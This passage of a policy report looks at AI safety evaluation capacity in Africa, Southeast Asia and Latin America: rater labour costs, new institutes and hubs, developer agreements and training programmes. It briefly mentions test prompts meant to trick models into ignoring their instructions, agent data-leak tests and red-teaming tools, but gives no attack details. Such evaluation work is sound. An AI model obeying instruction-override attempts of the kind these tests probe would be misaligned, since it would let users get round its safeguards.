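The 2025 multilingual joint test shows how much work a fairly modest evaluation takes. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how government institutes tested two openly released models in ten languages. The full set had 699 prompts: 251 attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, 148 about privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Running the full set on both models produced 1,398 answers per language, though some languages, such as Cantonese, used only part of it.

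Human raters decided whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and commented on borderline cases. Vij and colleagues do not report how long this took. The table is based on an assumed two minutes per answer, which may be too little for a long reply on tax evasion.

For comparison, it includes the computing time of a study by Akera and colleagues at Sunbird AI in Uganda. Besides their Kikuyu tests, they trained eight versions of OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on between one hour and 1,400 hours of Kinyarwanda. Adan and colleagues give the study's total as about 20 GPU-hours, but that is close to the time of the longest single run (20.9 hours), and the eight runs add up to far more. The totals below assume one processor per run and leave out the Kikuyu model, whose training time Akera and colleagues do not report.

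| Work | Basis | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| One rater, one language | 1,398 answers at 2 minutes (assumed) | 47 |
| Two raters, one language | The same answers, each rated twice | 93 |
| Two raters, three runs of the test | 4,194 answers, each rated twice | 280 |
| Two raters, one additional model | 699 answers, each rated twice | 47 |
| Computer time to produce the answers | 1,398 answers at 10 seconds (assumed) | 4 |
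| Speech study, training only | Eight reported runs | 86 |
| Speech study, training and testing | All reported Kinyarwanda times | 113 |

Double rating therefore takes slightly fewer hours than the speech study's computing, and it costs more only if an hour of a rater's time costs more than about 1.2 GPU-hours. The top Google price that Dias quotes comes to about $88 an hour. If that buys a machine with eight GPUs, as it probably does, each GPU costs about $11 an hour and the speech study's computing would cost about $1,240. Double rating would then cost more than the computing only if raters cost more than about $13 an hour. Many raters in Nairobi would cost less than that, but cheaper GPUs are also available, so either could cost more.

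But the speech study trained models, whereas the joint test only put questions to them. If each answer takes ten seconds to produce, generating the answers takes about four hours per language, and two raters need more than twenty times as long to rate them. Translating and checking the 699 prompts would take another 58 hours, assuming five minutes a prompt. It could well take longer, since the Canadian team found that machine translation into Cantonese kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. The speech study also took a great deal of human work, with 1,400 hours of speech to record before any transcription.

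Vij and colleagues based their results on a single run per language, and most languages had few raters and little cross-checking. They recommend repeated runs and more diverse raters, which would add to the labour. Three runs with double rating would take about seven working weeks per language, and each additional model would add more than another week. A programme also needs to keep its raters, because they learn how to apply the rules by discussing hard cases. The institutes added a "not applicable" label after such discussions during the exercise, and new raters would have to learn when to use it.

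Computing can cost more than labour in large evaluations such as HELM, whose 17.4 million answers nobody could rate by hand, and in the more demanding frontier tests, which use a lot of computing for each attempt. For a small test in a language that automated judges handle badly, human rating costs more than computing, so a grant that pays for processors and expects volunteers to do the rating covers only the smaller cost.

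### What the Partnership on AI recommends

Dias advises governments to start with a national assessment of AI risks, based on human rights law and involving both technical experts and the communities that AI affects. They should then match each risk to a method. Testing finished products matters especially in developing countries, where companies often build on models made elsewhere. If technical tests are too difficult, Dias recommends that countries begin by checking how organisations manage risk and whether the people doing assurance are competent.

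That last piece of advice is affordable, and a country with three specialists may have little choice but to follow it. The danger is that paperwork replaces testing. Dias wants both kinds of check wherever possible and, when resources are short, would give priority to critical uses such as health care, education and finance.

To build capacity, Dias calls for wider knowledge of AI among officials and the public, professional training, reliable internet access, local test data, and local or rented computing. Rich countries could lend experts and cloud computing, while poorer ones could pool data and equipment. The UN is setting up a Global Fund for AI to bring every country up to a minimum level of skills, computing, data and models, and Dias wants assurance to be a central part of it. Dias also proposes a worldwide assurance network that includes governments, companies and civil society groups.

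Governments would set the criteria for assurance through laws, guidance or technical standards. Brazil's proposed AI law, for instance, would require risk and impact assessments and let regulators accredit the people who carry them out. A law like this could create paying clients for local evaluators, which training cannot do.

Dias does not estimate what these measures would cost or how many people they would need. A full national risk assessment could occupy most of a small country's specialists for months, leaving them little time for testing. The labour figures above suggest starting with one important product and a team paid to test it more than once, then widening the work as more people gain experience.

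### How programmes measure success

People trained are the easiest result to count, followed by papers and projects, then completed tests. Decisions that somebody changed because of a test are the hardest. Regional programmes mostly report the first two. Carreras con Impacto lists its students' projects. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* points to the fellows' research posters and quotes the head of the partner organisation in Cape Town, who was delighted with the results. The posters are evidence that fellows did research, but not much evidence of whether South Africa can now test more AI systems than before.

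Larger programmes track their alumni's careers. MATS surveyed former fellows in 2025 and received 123 replies. In most of the cohorts it analysed, at least 90 per cent of respondents reported working at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni were more likely to reply, and that the survey cannot isolate the programme's effect. When asked how MATS had helped them, 32 respondents mentioned research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The last three can help someone get a job even if the fellowship has not made them much better at the work.

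Thomas-Walters audited 17 AI safety talent programmes, most of them American or British. None had published a comparison of its participants with similar people who did not take part. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and only one gave a full cost per outcome. No training programme in Africa, Southeast Asia or Latin America appears to have published an outcome evaluation with a comparison group either. The effect of any of these programmes on the supply of evaluators is therefore unknown.

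Thomas-Walters proposes a cheap way to test whether selective programmes lead more people to work on AI safety. These programmes score their applicants, and those just above the cut-off probably differ little from those just below it. A programme could look up both groups 18 months later and compare how many work full-time on AI safety. Most cohorts are too small for a reliable comparison on their own, so several programmes would have to pool their records, with applicants' consent or another sound legal basis.

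Ryan Kidd of MATS objected to this design because the fellowship mainly aims to get people into the field sooner, which a count of jobs would miss. Thomas-Walters pointed out that the same comparison could measure time to a first job. Others noted that a few exceptional fellows may account for most of a programme's value, while the comparison covers only borderline applicants. A small programme in Kampala might also have too few borderline applicants to compare.

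For regional programmes, the choice of outcome matters as much as the choice of comparison group. If the outcome is a job in AI safety, a Kenyan fellow who moves to a laboratory in London counts as a success, even though Kenya has lost an evaluator. A better measure would be whether alumni still test systems used in the region and can repeat those tests after the funding ends.

Changed decisions are the result closest to what a programme is funded to achieve. For example, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses that British testers found in GPT-5. A health ministry might likewise delay a chatbot after it failed in Kiswahili. To count such changes, a programme would have to record what the ministry planned before the test and what it did afterwards. The count would still be incomplete, because a sound test that finds a product safe may not change any decision.

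## Hubs and institutes in Africa

Governments, donors and researchers have announced or proposed several African AI safety bodies since 2025, but all are too new to judge by their effect on decisions. None appears to have published a test of an AI model. African tests have come from separate projects, such as Sunbird AI's work on speech recognition, and from Kenya's part in the International Network's joint exercises. The table separates what was in place by early December 2026 from what the backers still plan.

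| Body or agreement | In place | Planned or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| African Hub, Cape Town | Two lead organisations, a grant, research on harms to women and girls | Tools to detect AI risks in several African languages |
| Kenya AI Safety Institute | A passage in a draft policy | Model tests, red teaming, benchmarks, a record of incidents |
| Kenya's declaration with Anthropic | A signed document | Pilots, training, research |
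| AI Safety and Standards Centre, Eswatini | A partnership between two organisations | A testing laboratory, training, possibly certification |
| African AI Safety Institute | A white paper | An institute for the whole continent |

### The hub in Cape Town

The University of Cape Town launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in October 2025. The university's AI Initiative leads it with the Global Center on AI Governance, a South African research organisation. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office and Canada's International Development Research Centre fund it through AI for Development, a programme with 13 such research labs, according to the news site iAfrica.

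The size of the grant is unclear. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) calls it a multi-year grant but gives no sum in its account of the hub. The £2.75 million mentioned alongside the hub in iAfrica's report of Britain's announcement is for a separate project, which will run experiments on the real effects of AI tools in Africa and Asia.

The hub has three years to do research, train people and influence policy. Its partners include Masakhane, a network of researchers who work on African languages. The hub has promised openly available research, tools that detect AI risks in several African languages, and training for students and policymakers. At the launch, Jonathan Shock, the AI Initiative's interim director, said that much of the world's safety work had concentrated on existential risks, and that researchers had paid far less attention to election disinformation,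 surveillance and the effects on jobs in African societies. The hub therefore focuses more on harms from AI systems already in use, although its remit also includes protecting AI systems from attack.

The main work under way by early 2026 was on harms to women and girls. Researchers hold learning circles with community organisations and use what they hear to classify these harms and build a register of them. They also look for gaps in existing policies.

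A register could supply the first step of a test. If women in several towns report that strangers use image generators to make sexual pictures of them, an evaluator knows which requests to try and in which languages. The method works best for harms people can see, and would miss a risk score that a welfare office calculates without telling the family.

Outsiders could judge the detection tools more easily by running them on known examples of disinformation in Hausa or isiZulu and counting the errors. But these tools also need engineers, labelled examples and native speakers for every language, and three years is a short time to build and check them.

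### Kenya's institute

Kenya is the International Network's only African member, but it has no AI safety institute. Mabonga's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya's Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, represented the country at the first meeting. President William Ruto created Thigo's post in March 2024. The envoy's office is within the Office of the President and the State Department for Foreign Affairs. Opoku's *What Kenya gets right on AI governance* recommends it as a model for other African states, whose diplomats often lack technical knowledge. An office like this can get a country into the network, but testing models requires engineers and raters.

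Kenya's draft national policy on AI and other emerging technologies includes a plan for an institute. The Ministry of Information, Communications, and the Digital Economy's *Call for Comments on the Draft Kenya Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy* (2026) gave the public until 4 August 2026 to comment. Techpoint Africa's *Kenya's draft AI policy is open for public feedback* describes the proposed institute as an independent technical centre that would test models, carry out red teaming, build benchmarks and track incidents. It would also assess high-risk systems for bias, security and compliance with ethical standards before they are widely deployed, according to The Star's *State tightens rules on AI use of Kenyans' data* (2026).

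Neither account gives a budget or staff count. Human rating is slow, so an institute that checked every high-risk system in both Kiswahili and English would need a large staff or a short list of systems.

The legal basis is weak. Issaias and Khaoma (2026) point out in *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape* that the draft policy creates no binding obligations. The government would need a law to give an institute or a regulator any power over companies. The policy promises such a law, which would also establish a national AI council. But Kambua (2026) notes in *CIPESA Urges Kenya to Align and Strengthen Its Draft AI Policy* that the draft does not acknowledge a similar bill that was already before the Senate. CIPESA is a group that works on technology policy in eastern and southern Africa.

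That bill would give much of the institute's proposed work to a new AI Commissioner. Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) lists the commissioner's duties as assessing the risks of AI systems, auditing them and monitoring them once they are on the market. The commissioner could also demand records and impose fines, according to *Contextualising the AI Bill 2026 within Kenya's Evolving AI Governance Ecosystem*, an analysis by CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. Failing to assess a high-risk system could bring a fine of up to 5 million shillings, two years in prison or both.

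In early December 2026 a Senate committee advised the Senate not to proceed with the bill, arguing that legislation should wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). If senators agree, Kenya avoids having two bodies with overlapping duties but postpones the power to demand records. An institute without that power could still test any chatbot it can query, but it could not make a lender hand over the data behind a credit score or stop a ministry from using a system that had failed.

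Britain's institute also relies on agreements with companies, but it can offer money and experience in return. A new Kenyan team would have less to bargain with, so legal powers would matter more. CIPESA wants the proposed council to have explicit authority to audit, obtain information and enforce compliance, and to report directly to Parliament. It also warns that many Kenyan institutions lack resources and that the state will have to pay to keep skilled staff.

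Kenya's reputation as Africa's leader in this field depends partly on a low standard. Segun and colleagues used the Global Index on Responsible AI, which looked for evidence of work on safety, accuracy and reliability in 41 African countries and found some in 11. Only Kenya had evidence in all three categories (government frameworks, government actions and work outside government). But the evidence of a framework was a digital masterplan that called for a future AI strategy, and CIPIT reports that Kenya's overall score in the index was 8.79 out of 100. Data collection ended in November 2023, so these results leave out Kenya's 2025 national AI strategy and any other later work.

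### The declaration with Anthropic

On 22 September 2026 Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. iAfrica (2026) lists four areas of cooperation: AI skills, research, uses in public services, and AI safety and evaluation. The declaration allows for later pilots, training programmes and research with Kenyan institutions. The two sides announced no money, computing power, tools or timetable, and the declaration has not yet given Kenya any capacity to test AI systems.

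The agreement followed several months of talks. *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) reported in July that Thigo and Anthropic's leaders had discussed health care, education, training for public servants and research on African priorities. Under these plans, the Kenyan state would use Anthropic's products while learning to evaluate them.

Working with a developer has advantages for a country in Kenya's position. Anthropic's staff know how to test its models, and the company could give a Kenyan team free queries, early access to new versions or access to a model's internals. It could also fix the problems the team found. For instance, if Claude refused a dangerous request in English but answered it in Kiswahili, Anthropic might be able to protect users everywhere within weeks of the team reporting it.

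Anthropic can also see misuse that outside testers cannot. Earlier in September, it reported that somebody in Kenya had used Claude to write political posts ahead of the 2027 election, 50 at a time, with instructions to make them look spontaneous. The posts praised the energy minister and claimed that the opposition was splitting. Anthropic found no evidence of government involvement and said the posts had not reached real users.

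iAfrica takes that report as a demonstration of the skills that the declaration promises to develop. It does demonstrate one of them. A tester in Nairobi could find out whether Claude will write such posts, but only Anthropic can see that a customer has asked for them. Catching customers who misuse a product is still a different task from letting outsiders look for faults in it, and Anthropic decided which cases to publish.

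Suppose Kenyan evaluators find that Claude gives unsafe advice to parents in Kiswahili, and Anthropic is slow to fix it. The evaluators would have to decide whether to publish while Anthropic supplied their access, trained their colleagues and ran a pilot in the health ministry. That decision would be difficult even if nobody threatened them, especially if they had to reapply to Anthropic for access to the next version.

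Dependence on one developer can also distort comparisons between models. A team that learns testing from that developer may adopt its view of which harms matter and judge its products too leniently. Or the team may find more faults in the model it can examine closely, making rival models look safer than they are.

Kenya could reduce these problems by agreeing terms before the first test. Evaluators would need the right to publish their findings after the developer has had a fixed period to fix any faults, and they would need to keep their access after an unfavourable report. Someone other than the developer should pay their salaries, and they should test competing models with the same questions. Kenya has also approached OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and others, which makes it less dependent on any one company, though all of them have products to promote.

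Governments may be easier partners in this respect. In September 2026 Capital FM reported that Kenya was working with countries including Britain and Australia on a declaration about AI safety, in discussions that have stressed protecting children. That too is only an announcement, but the British institute has no model of its own to defend and could lend methods and staff.

Company money is also a concern in South Africa. The Global Center, which co-leads the Cape Town hub, has Google and Meta among its partners and has run a fully funded course with Google. The hub's own grant comes from two governments, so the hub is freer to criticise those companies than it would be if they funded it.

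iAfrica calls the Anthropic agreement a reasonable interim position until Kenya has an institute to supervise such arrangements. That seems right for training and for finding faults that the company is willing to fix. A ministry deciding whether to buy Claude would need evidence from people who do not depend on Anthropic.

### The standards centre in Eswatini

The Eswatini Standards Authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in Mbabane on 27 October 2026 with AICE Africa, the Kenyan organisation that uses cryptographic methods in its testing. The authority contributes leadership, standards expertise and national coordination, and AICE Africa contributes technical work and training. The Standard and allAfrica covered the launch but did not name a funder or give a budget.

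The centre will start with the authority's own operations. The partners are building EswasaOne, an AI platform that will combine information on standards, certification and inspection, with a chatbot to help people use it. The centre will later train standards officers, auditors and regulators, and offer services to industry.

The testing laboratory is still a proposal. It would assess AI systems against international standards and take account of African languages, data, infrastructure and social conditions. The Standard reports that the laboratory would also develop shared assessment methods and benchmarking resources, and publish a baseline report on AI standards in Africa. The partners have planned a summit for July 2027, but the launch reports give no opening date for the laboratory.

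Certification is further away. The partners say it depends on validated methods, qualified staff and suitable accreditation. It makes sense to put these first, because a certificate issued before anyone had checked the methods could wrongly reassure a hospital about a product that was never properly tested. The two ISO standards that the centre plans to use cover the management of AI and its risks, so testing a product's answers in siSwati would require separate questions and raters.

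Businesses and public bodies already go to a standards authority for certification and inspection, which gives it one advantage over a university hub. They could become paying customers for AI tests, which many new evaluators lack. But the authority and AICE Africa will be developing their own AI system, EswasaOne, while they learn to evaluate other people's. EswasaOne would be a useful first product to test, preferably with outside assessors so that its developers aren't left to evaluate it themselves.

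### A continental institute and the Africa AI Council

In 2025 Segun and colleagues proposed an African AI Safety Institute that would test models developed in Africa, study the region's risks and design policies to reduce them. It would set up local teams for particular problems, such as disinformation, and represent African priorities abroad. It would also seek enough computing power to run automated evaluations of frontier models. These evaluations are important because many Africans use models built elsewhere, but they are also likely to be the institute's most expensive task, and the paper does not specify a budget or host.

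Alongside the institute, the paper calls for a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security with a mandate of at least ten years. Among other things, the forum would negotiate collectively with technology companies over terms and safeguards for African users. This could help with the weakness in Kenya's position, because a developer that might refuse one government long-term access or the right to publish would find it harder to refuse 55 member states asking together.

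A hub in Cape Town now does part of what the paper proposed. Jonathan Shock and Rachel Adams, the Global Center's head, co-wrote the paper and now lead the hub, which the Global Center presents as a sequel to the paper. The hub does research, training and policy work across borders, but it is a university project with donor funding and a three-year plan. No group of African governments has authorized it to test systems on their behalf. The continental institute remains a proposal, and Orembo was still calling for one under the African Union in 2026.

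The African Union's 2024 AI strategy called for common technical standards, an annual safety conference and an expert group on AI, peace and security. The Union has since appointed the group, which advises on policy and so does not add to the continent's ability to test models.

Smart Africa, an alliance of 40 African countries, initiated the Africa AI Council, and a summit in Kigali endorsed it in April 2025. A month later, Wiaterek and colleagues wrote that the Council had not yet published an agenda. They expected it to focus on building an African AI industry and to avoid heavy regulation.

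Their temporary working group would advise the Council and speak for it at international meetings. The permanent task force would then check that AI models deployed in Africa met its safety standards. They described Africa as excluded from the International Network's discussions, although Kenya had joined the Network six months earlier. They evidently did not think one country's membership represented the continent.

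It is unclear whether the Council has acted on either recommendation. Because it exists to promote an industry, it would also be an awkward host for people who may have to call that industry's products unsafe. Wiaterek and colleagues partly anticipate this problem by asking for a working group independent enough to cooperate with others, and by listing the task force's autonomy among the questions to settle. The task force would also need secure funding and the right to publish without the Council's approval.

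### Training groups

Wiaterek and colleagues suggest that the task force build on existing groups, including the ILINA Program, Action Lab Africa and the Wits MIND Institute in Johannesburg. ILINA has published a 2024 analysis by Grace Chege of the African Union's AI strategy. Segun and colleagues cite her analysis when they observe that the strategy puts little emphasis on technical safety measures. Such research helps a government decide what to ask of an evaluator, even before it has evaluators of its own.

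The Global Center reports the largest training numbers. It says it has trained more than 150 researchers, policymakers and innovators in responsible AI through its courses and programmes. In 2025 it ran a one-week course on AI and human rights with the University of Pretoria and two five-week courses on ethics and policy with the University of Cape Town. It planned the first round of a free online course for 200 people and raised the intake to more than 1,000 because of demand. Those 1,000 are people who registered, and many students usually drop out of online courses.

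These courses mainly teach law, ethics, policy and economics. Their graduates might help define a harm or draft a regulation, but few will have learned to write test items, check an automated judge or calculate a margin of error. Cape Town's hub also plans to offer hands-on training, which could fill some of this gap.

A lack of interest does not seem to be the main constraint. When the Global Center sought researchers for the second edition of its Global Index on Responsible AI, more than 1,000 people applied, and it built a network of about 150. The call was open worldwide, and the work was collecting evidence about policies and institutions. A funded evaluation team in Nairobi or Cape Town would probably still get plenty of applicants, but it would have to teach many of them how to test a model.

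## Singapore and the Southeast Asian network

Southeast Asia has a working government institute in Singapore and plans for a regional network run from Kuala Lumpur. The eleven-member Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a declaration on the network in October 2025. Singapore's neighbours could rely on its institute, build up the shared network, or do both.

### Singapore's institute

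On 22 May 2024 the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, named the existing Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University as Singapore's AI safety institute, as the university announced in *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024). IMDA sets policy and deals with foreign governments, while the centre does the technical work with IMDA's help, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us*.

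It is hard to tell how much Singapore spends on testing AI because the safety institute gives no separate figure for it. The Digital Trust Centre has had a $50 million grant, presumably in Singapore dollars, from IMDA and the National Research Foundation since October 2022, more than a year and a half before it became the safety institute. The centre also works on privacy, digital identity and secure computing, and aims to train 100 researchers. The whole grant is smaller than the British institute's budget for a single year.

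Much of the testing focuses on non-English languages and on AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The institute worked with Japan's institute on translating local safety benchmarks, and with Canada's on whether automated judges score consistently across languages. It also worked with South Korea's to test whether agents leak data during routine tasks, for example by attaching a salary list to an email that needed only the minutes of a meeting. It also studies emotional dependence on AI. It holds workshops and red-teaming challenges for partners in ASEAN and the wider Asia-Pacific region, one of which drew over 350 participants from nine countries in late 2024.

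Singapore has recently sought closer ties with AI developers. In June 2026 IMDA and Microsoft agreed to work on ways of testing models, including how safely they operate in different languages. The two sides were still exploring how Singapore might get access to frontier models, The Straits Times reported in *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*. IMDA pointed out that Microsoft's cloud service offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as its own. But a cloud company that sells queries to another firm's model may not be able to let testers examine the model's internals.

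In October Anthropic signed a memorandum with Singapore's digital ministry and promised technical exchanges to evaluate its models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*. The article does not mention access to models before release or to their weights. It does say that Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's main backers and led a $30 billion funding round in February 2026. A harsh report on Claude from Singapore's institute could therefore cost the Singaporean state money. Nothing suggests that this investment has influenced a test, but a neighbouring country relying on Singapore's evaluations would want to know about it.

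### What Moonshot does

Moonshot is a free program for testing language models and products built on them. IMDA and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in May 2024 after consulting companies such as DataRobot (The Straits Times, *S’pore rolls out new toolkit to test gen AI safety*). Members of the International Network have since used it for a joint test of agents in several languages.

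Moonshot sends test questions to a model, records the answers and scores them. To connect it to a model from a large provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the user enters an API key, the password that identifies a paying account. A product on a private server needs a connector, a short piece of code that lets Moonshot send it questions and read its replies. The AI Verify Foundation designed these connectors to need as little code as possible.

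Users can then choose from the built-in benchmarks, some of them from HELM and Google's BIG-bench, or load their own questions. For red teaming, they can type attacks by hand or use modules that generate them automatically. The AI Verify Foundation (2024) advertises that Moonshot runs on the user's own computers, so the user controls the testing and decides who sees the report. If the model is hosted abroad, the questions still leave the country, so testers should remove personal details first.

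If Cambodia's labour ministry wanted to check a Khmer chatbot that advises people going to work abroad, an engineer would need Python 3.11 and Git, two free and common programming tools, and the chatbot's supplier would have to provide access. Staff who know the recruitment trade could write 300 questions about fees, confiscated passports and fake job offers. At two minutes an answer, two raters would need ten hours each to score the results. The whole test might take a few weeks, mostly spent writing good questions.

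The ministry could run the same questions after every update, or on a rival product before signing a contract. It could also borrow test designs. IMDA has written a starter kit for testing applications built on language models, and is adding the recommended tests to Moonshot over time. In October 2026 it published another kit for agents, which covers which tools an agent used, what information it opened and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA consulted more than 20 companies on it, including Amazon and Google, along with Singapore's institute, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*.

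Moonshot spares the ministry very little language work, since HELM and BIG-bench are mostly in English. Singapore's Government Technology Agency had to contribute a separate tool to catch abusive language in Singlish, the local form of English. Somebody in Phnom Penh would have to do the same for Khmer slang.

Moonshot also suits an owner testing its own product better than a regulator investigating someone else's. The AI Verify Foundation describes Moonshot's users as developers, compliance teams and the owners of AI systems, who can all connect to the product whenever they like. A regulator would need the owner's consent or a legal power to demand access. Moonshot would be of little use for testing a system that scores welfare applicants from a database, because such a system takes no typed questions.

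### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network, known as ASEAN AI Safe, and ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed it in January 2025. A Malaysian government agency then studied its feasibility and consulted the other member states, according to MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025). ASEAN's leaders adopted the declaration establishing the network at a summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025.

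The declaration makes participation voluntary and creates no binding duties. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, encouraging work across disciplines, and helping to develop national and regional safeguards. The network is also meant to support two existing ASEAN groups, one of senior digital officials and one on AI governance. CADE does not list model testing, so the network appears to be a forum for officials and researchers rather than a laboratory, although it could coordinate research that includes tests.

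Under the declaration, ministers were to define the network's funding and working arrangements later, and Malaysia was to return with a formal proposal. In December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) described the plan as a secretariat in Malaysia under a governing council of senior ASEAN officials.

The ministers met in Hanoi in January 2026. Gobind Singh Deo, Malaysia's digital minister, said afterwards that they had endorsed the leaders' declaration and that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur, according to Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026). The ministers' own statement, ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), mentions the network in half a sentence, as one of the bodies supporting the working group on AI governance, which is in charge of joint safety efforts. The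 activities it lists are sharing good practice on AI infrastructure, exploring practical uses of AI and setting up sandboxes (supervised trials of new products). The declaration contains no budget and no plan for testing models.

The secretariat is late. In October 2025 Gobind said the headquarters would open early the next year (The Star, *Asean AI Safety Network regional HQ to be established in KL*, 2025). In July 2026 ASEAN's secretary-general was still promising, in a speech in Shanghai, that the network "will be formally established within this year" (Kao, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*, 2026). Neither ASEAN nor Malaysia appears to have announced an opening since then, or published a budget, a staff count or any test results.

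Testing may never have been the network's main purpose. Adrian Marcellus, who heads the agency that led the feasibility study, told the news site GovInsider that the network should pool the members' strengths and win them a "better voice on the global stage" (Gonzalez, in *The ASEAN AI Safety Network to advance AI safety for the region*). A secretariat of diplomats could do that well, but it could not determine whether the Cambodian ministry's chatbot is safe.

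### Malaysia, Vietnam and the training groups

In July 2026 Malaysia announced its own institute, the Malaysian AI Safety Institute, on the same day that Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim launched AI Malaysia Berhad, a state company that coordinates national AI policy. The institute is to assess and red-team AI systems, train people and help develop standards, according to the technology site Lowyat.NET in *Govt Launches AI Malaysia Berhad To Lead National AI Strategy, Replacing NAIO*. Lowyat.NET also reports that AI Malaysia Berhad will serve as the national AI *security* institute. It is unclear how the two will divide the work.

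In October 2026, Gobind described "AI Safe" as an initiative led by AI Malaysia Berhad that assesses AI security risks and develops safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *MIMOS expands digital trust and AI security efforts*. "AI Safe" could be the ASEAN network or a domestic programme with nearly the same name, so his description is not good evidence that the regional secretariat has begun work.

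A Malaysian institute with engineers would help the network, because the secretariat could call on technical staff in the same city. But the Malaysian government also wants the country to become a regional hub for AI safety, which Singapore already is. The two countries could compete for specialists and for agreements with developers.

In September 2026 Vietnam's deputy science minister proposed that China and the ASEAN countries cooperate on safety testing, with joint research and shared methods of assessing risk (VietnamPlus' *Vietnam seeks to build safe AI future with China, ASEAN* (2026)). He wanted the tests to take account of local languages and cultures. Cooperation would give a small country more choice of partners, and Chinese developers publish many of the strongest open models. However, the proposal is a few months old, and China, whose companies make the models, would have the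 same conflict of interest as Anthropic has in Kenya.

Independent groups in the region, such as AI Safety Asia, which runs short courses in Indonesia, have so far done more to inform officials than to train testers. None appears to run a longer programme that trains people to carry out evaluations.

### A lead country or a shared body

Singapore is the obvious candidate to test AI systems for its neighbours, though it has not formally agreed to do so and its published list of work includes no test that another ASEAN government commissioned. *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026) reports that the country will chair ASEAN in 2027 and plans to promote shared AI tools across the region.

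Having a lead country saves money mainly because the other countries don't need to hire their own engineers. The language work costs about the same whoever organises it. By the earlier estimates for the 2025 joint test, translation and double rating take about 150 hours per language, or about 1,500 hours for all ten. That is less than a year's work for one person, but it has to be divided among speakers of each language. The same few engineers, however, can run the test in every language. If eleven countries each hired two, the region would pay for 22 engineers when five or six might be enough.

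A shared body could make the same saving, but only if it employed a central technical team, and ASEAN's members would first have to agree who pays for that team. Singapore can spend its own money without such an agreement, but it would then have little reason to start with Lao or Tetum, whose speakers are few and mostly poor.

Singapore has also moved much faster than the ASEAN network. It held a red-teaming challenge with nine countries about six months after naming its institute, whereas the network still did not formally exist 18 months after ministers endorsed the project. Part of the reason is that Singapore's Digital Trust Centre had already opened in 2022. The other part is that many governments have to agree on the network's work, and they will still have to after the secretariat opens. Developers now release new models every few months, so a test delayed until a yearly meeting of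 ministers may well cover a version that is no longer in use.

The best argument for a shared body is that it would give other countries a say in the testing. If Singapore does the testing, it chooses which harms and languages to cover and what counts as a pass, and its agreements with developers may stop it from sharing what it learns. Indonesia is also unlikely to give its citizens' welfare records to a foreign institute. A member with a seat on the shared body's governing council could at least argue for its own priorities. But the seats belong to governments, and a council of senior officials might be reluctant to approve a test that could embarrass one of its members. CADE notes that the declaration names civil society as a partner, which would help if civil society groups could propose tests and see the results.

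The two arrangements can work together. Singapore could supply the engineers and software, while the secretariat collected the members' priorities and recruited raters in each country. Because Moonshot is open, an engineer in Jakarta with the same questions and an API key could repeat a Singaporean test and check the scores, which makes relying on Singapore less risky. Outside engineers could not repeat tests this way on a model that only Singapore had access to before release. For such a model, Singapore's neighbours would need a promise before testing starts that they will see the questions and answers as well as the verdict.

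## Latin America: research groups without a state institute

Students, volunteers and academics in Latin America research AI safety, mostly without permanent posts or senior colleagues to learn from. The oldest of their groups date from 2022. The region has no counterpart to Singapore's institute, nor a network of governments like the one ASEAN is planning.

As of early December 2026, no government in the region appeared to run an AI safety institute. According to UK AISI, the International Network still had no Latin American member when it met in Seoul that summer. Peru has binding rules on AI, and Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico have bills, but none sets up an institute to test models.

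### The Buenos Aires hub

The largest group is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH), which has close ties to the University of Buenos Aires. Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded it in 2024. According to its 2026 funding appeal, *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, BAISH has more than 250 people in its WhatsApp group. Its monthly social events attract 50 to 80 people, about half of them newcomers.

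The introductory course lasts 13 weeks. Students meet for two and a half hours on Friday afternoons, read for two or three more hours a week, and finish with a small mentored project. To earn a certificate, they must attend seven of the nine taught sessions and complete the project, according to BAISH. The hub has run twelve courses, eight using material from the training organisation BlueDot Impact. Just over 80 people have taken part in its courses and research workshop, so classes are small.

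In the Tuesday workshop, members discuss a recent safety paper and then program its method themselves. This is good preparation for an evaluator, because a paper may leave out the wording of a prompt or which answers were discarded, and people who try to reproduce the result soon learn how much those choices matter. BAISH asks for about three hours of preparation a week and a good level of English. The language requirement makes sense because most of the papers are in English, but it excludes some of the nurses and social workers who could tell an evaluator how a system fails in Argentina.

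### The AISAR scholarship and the hub's research

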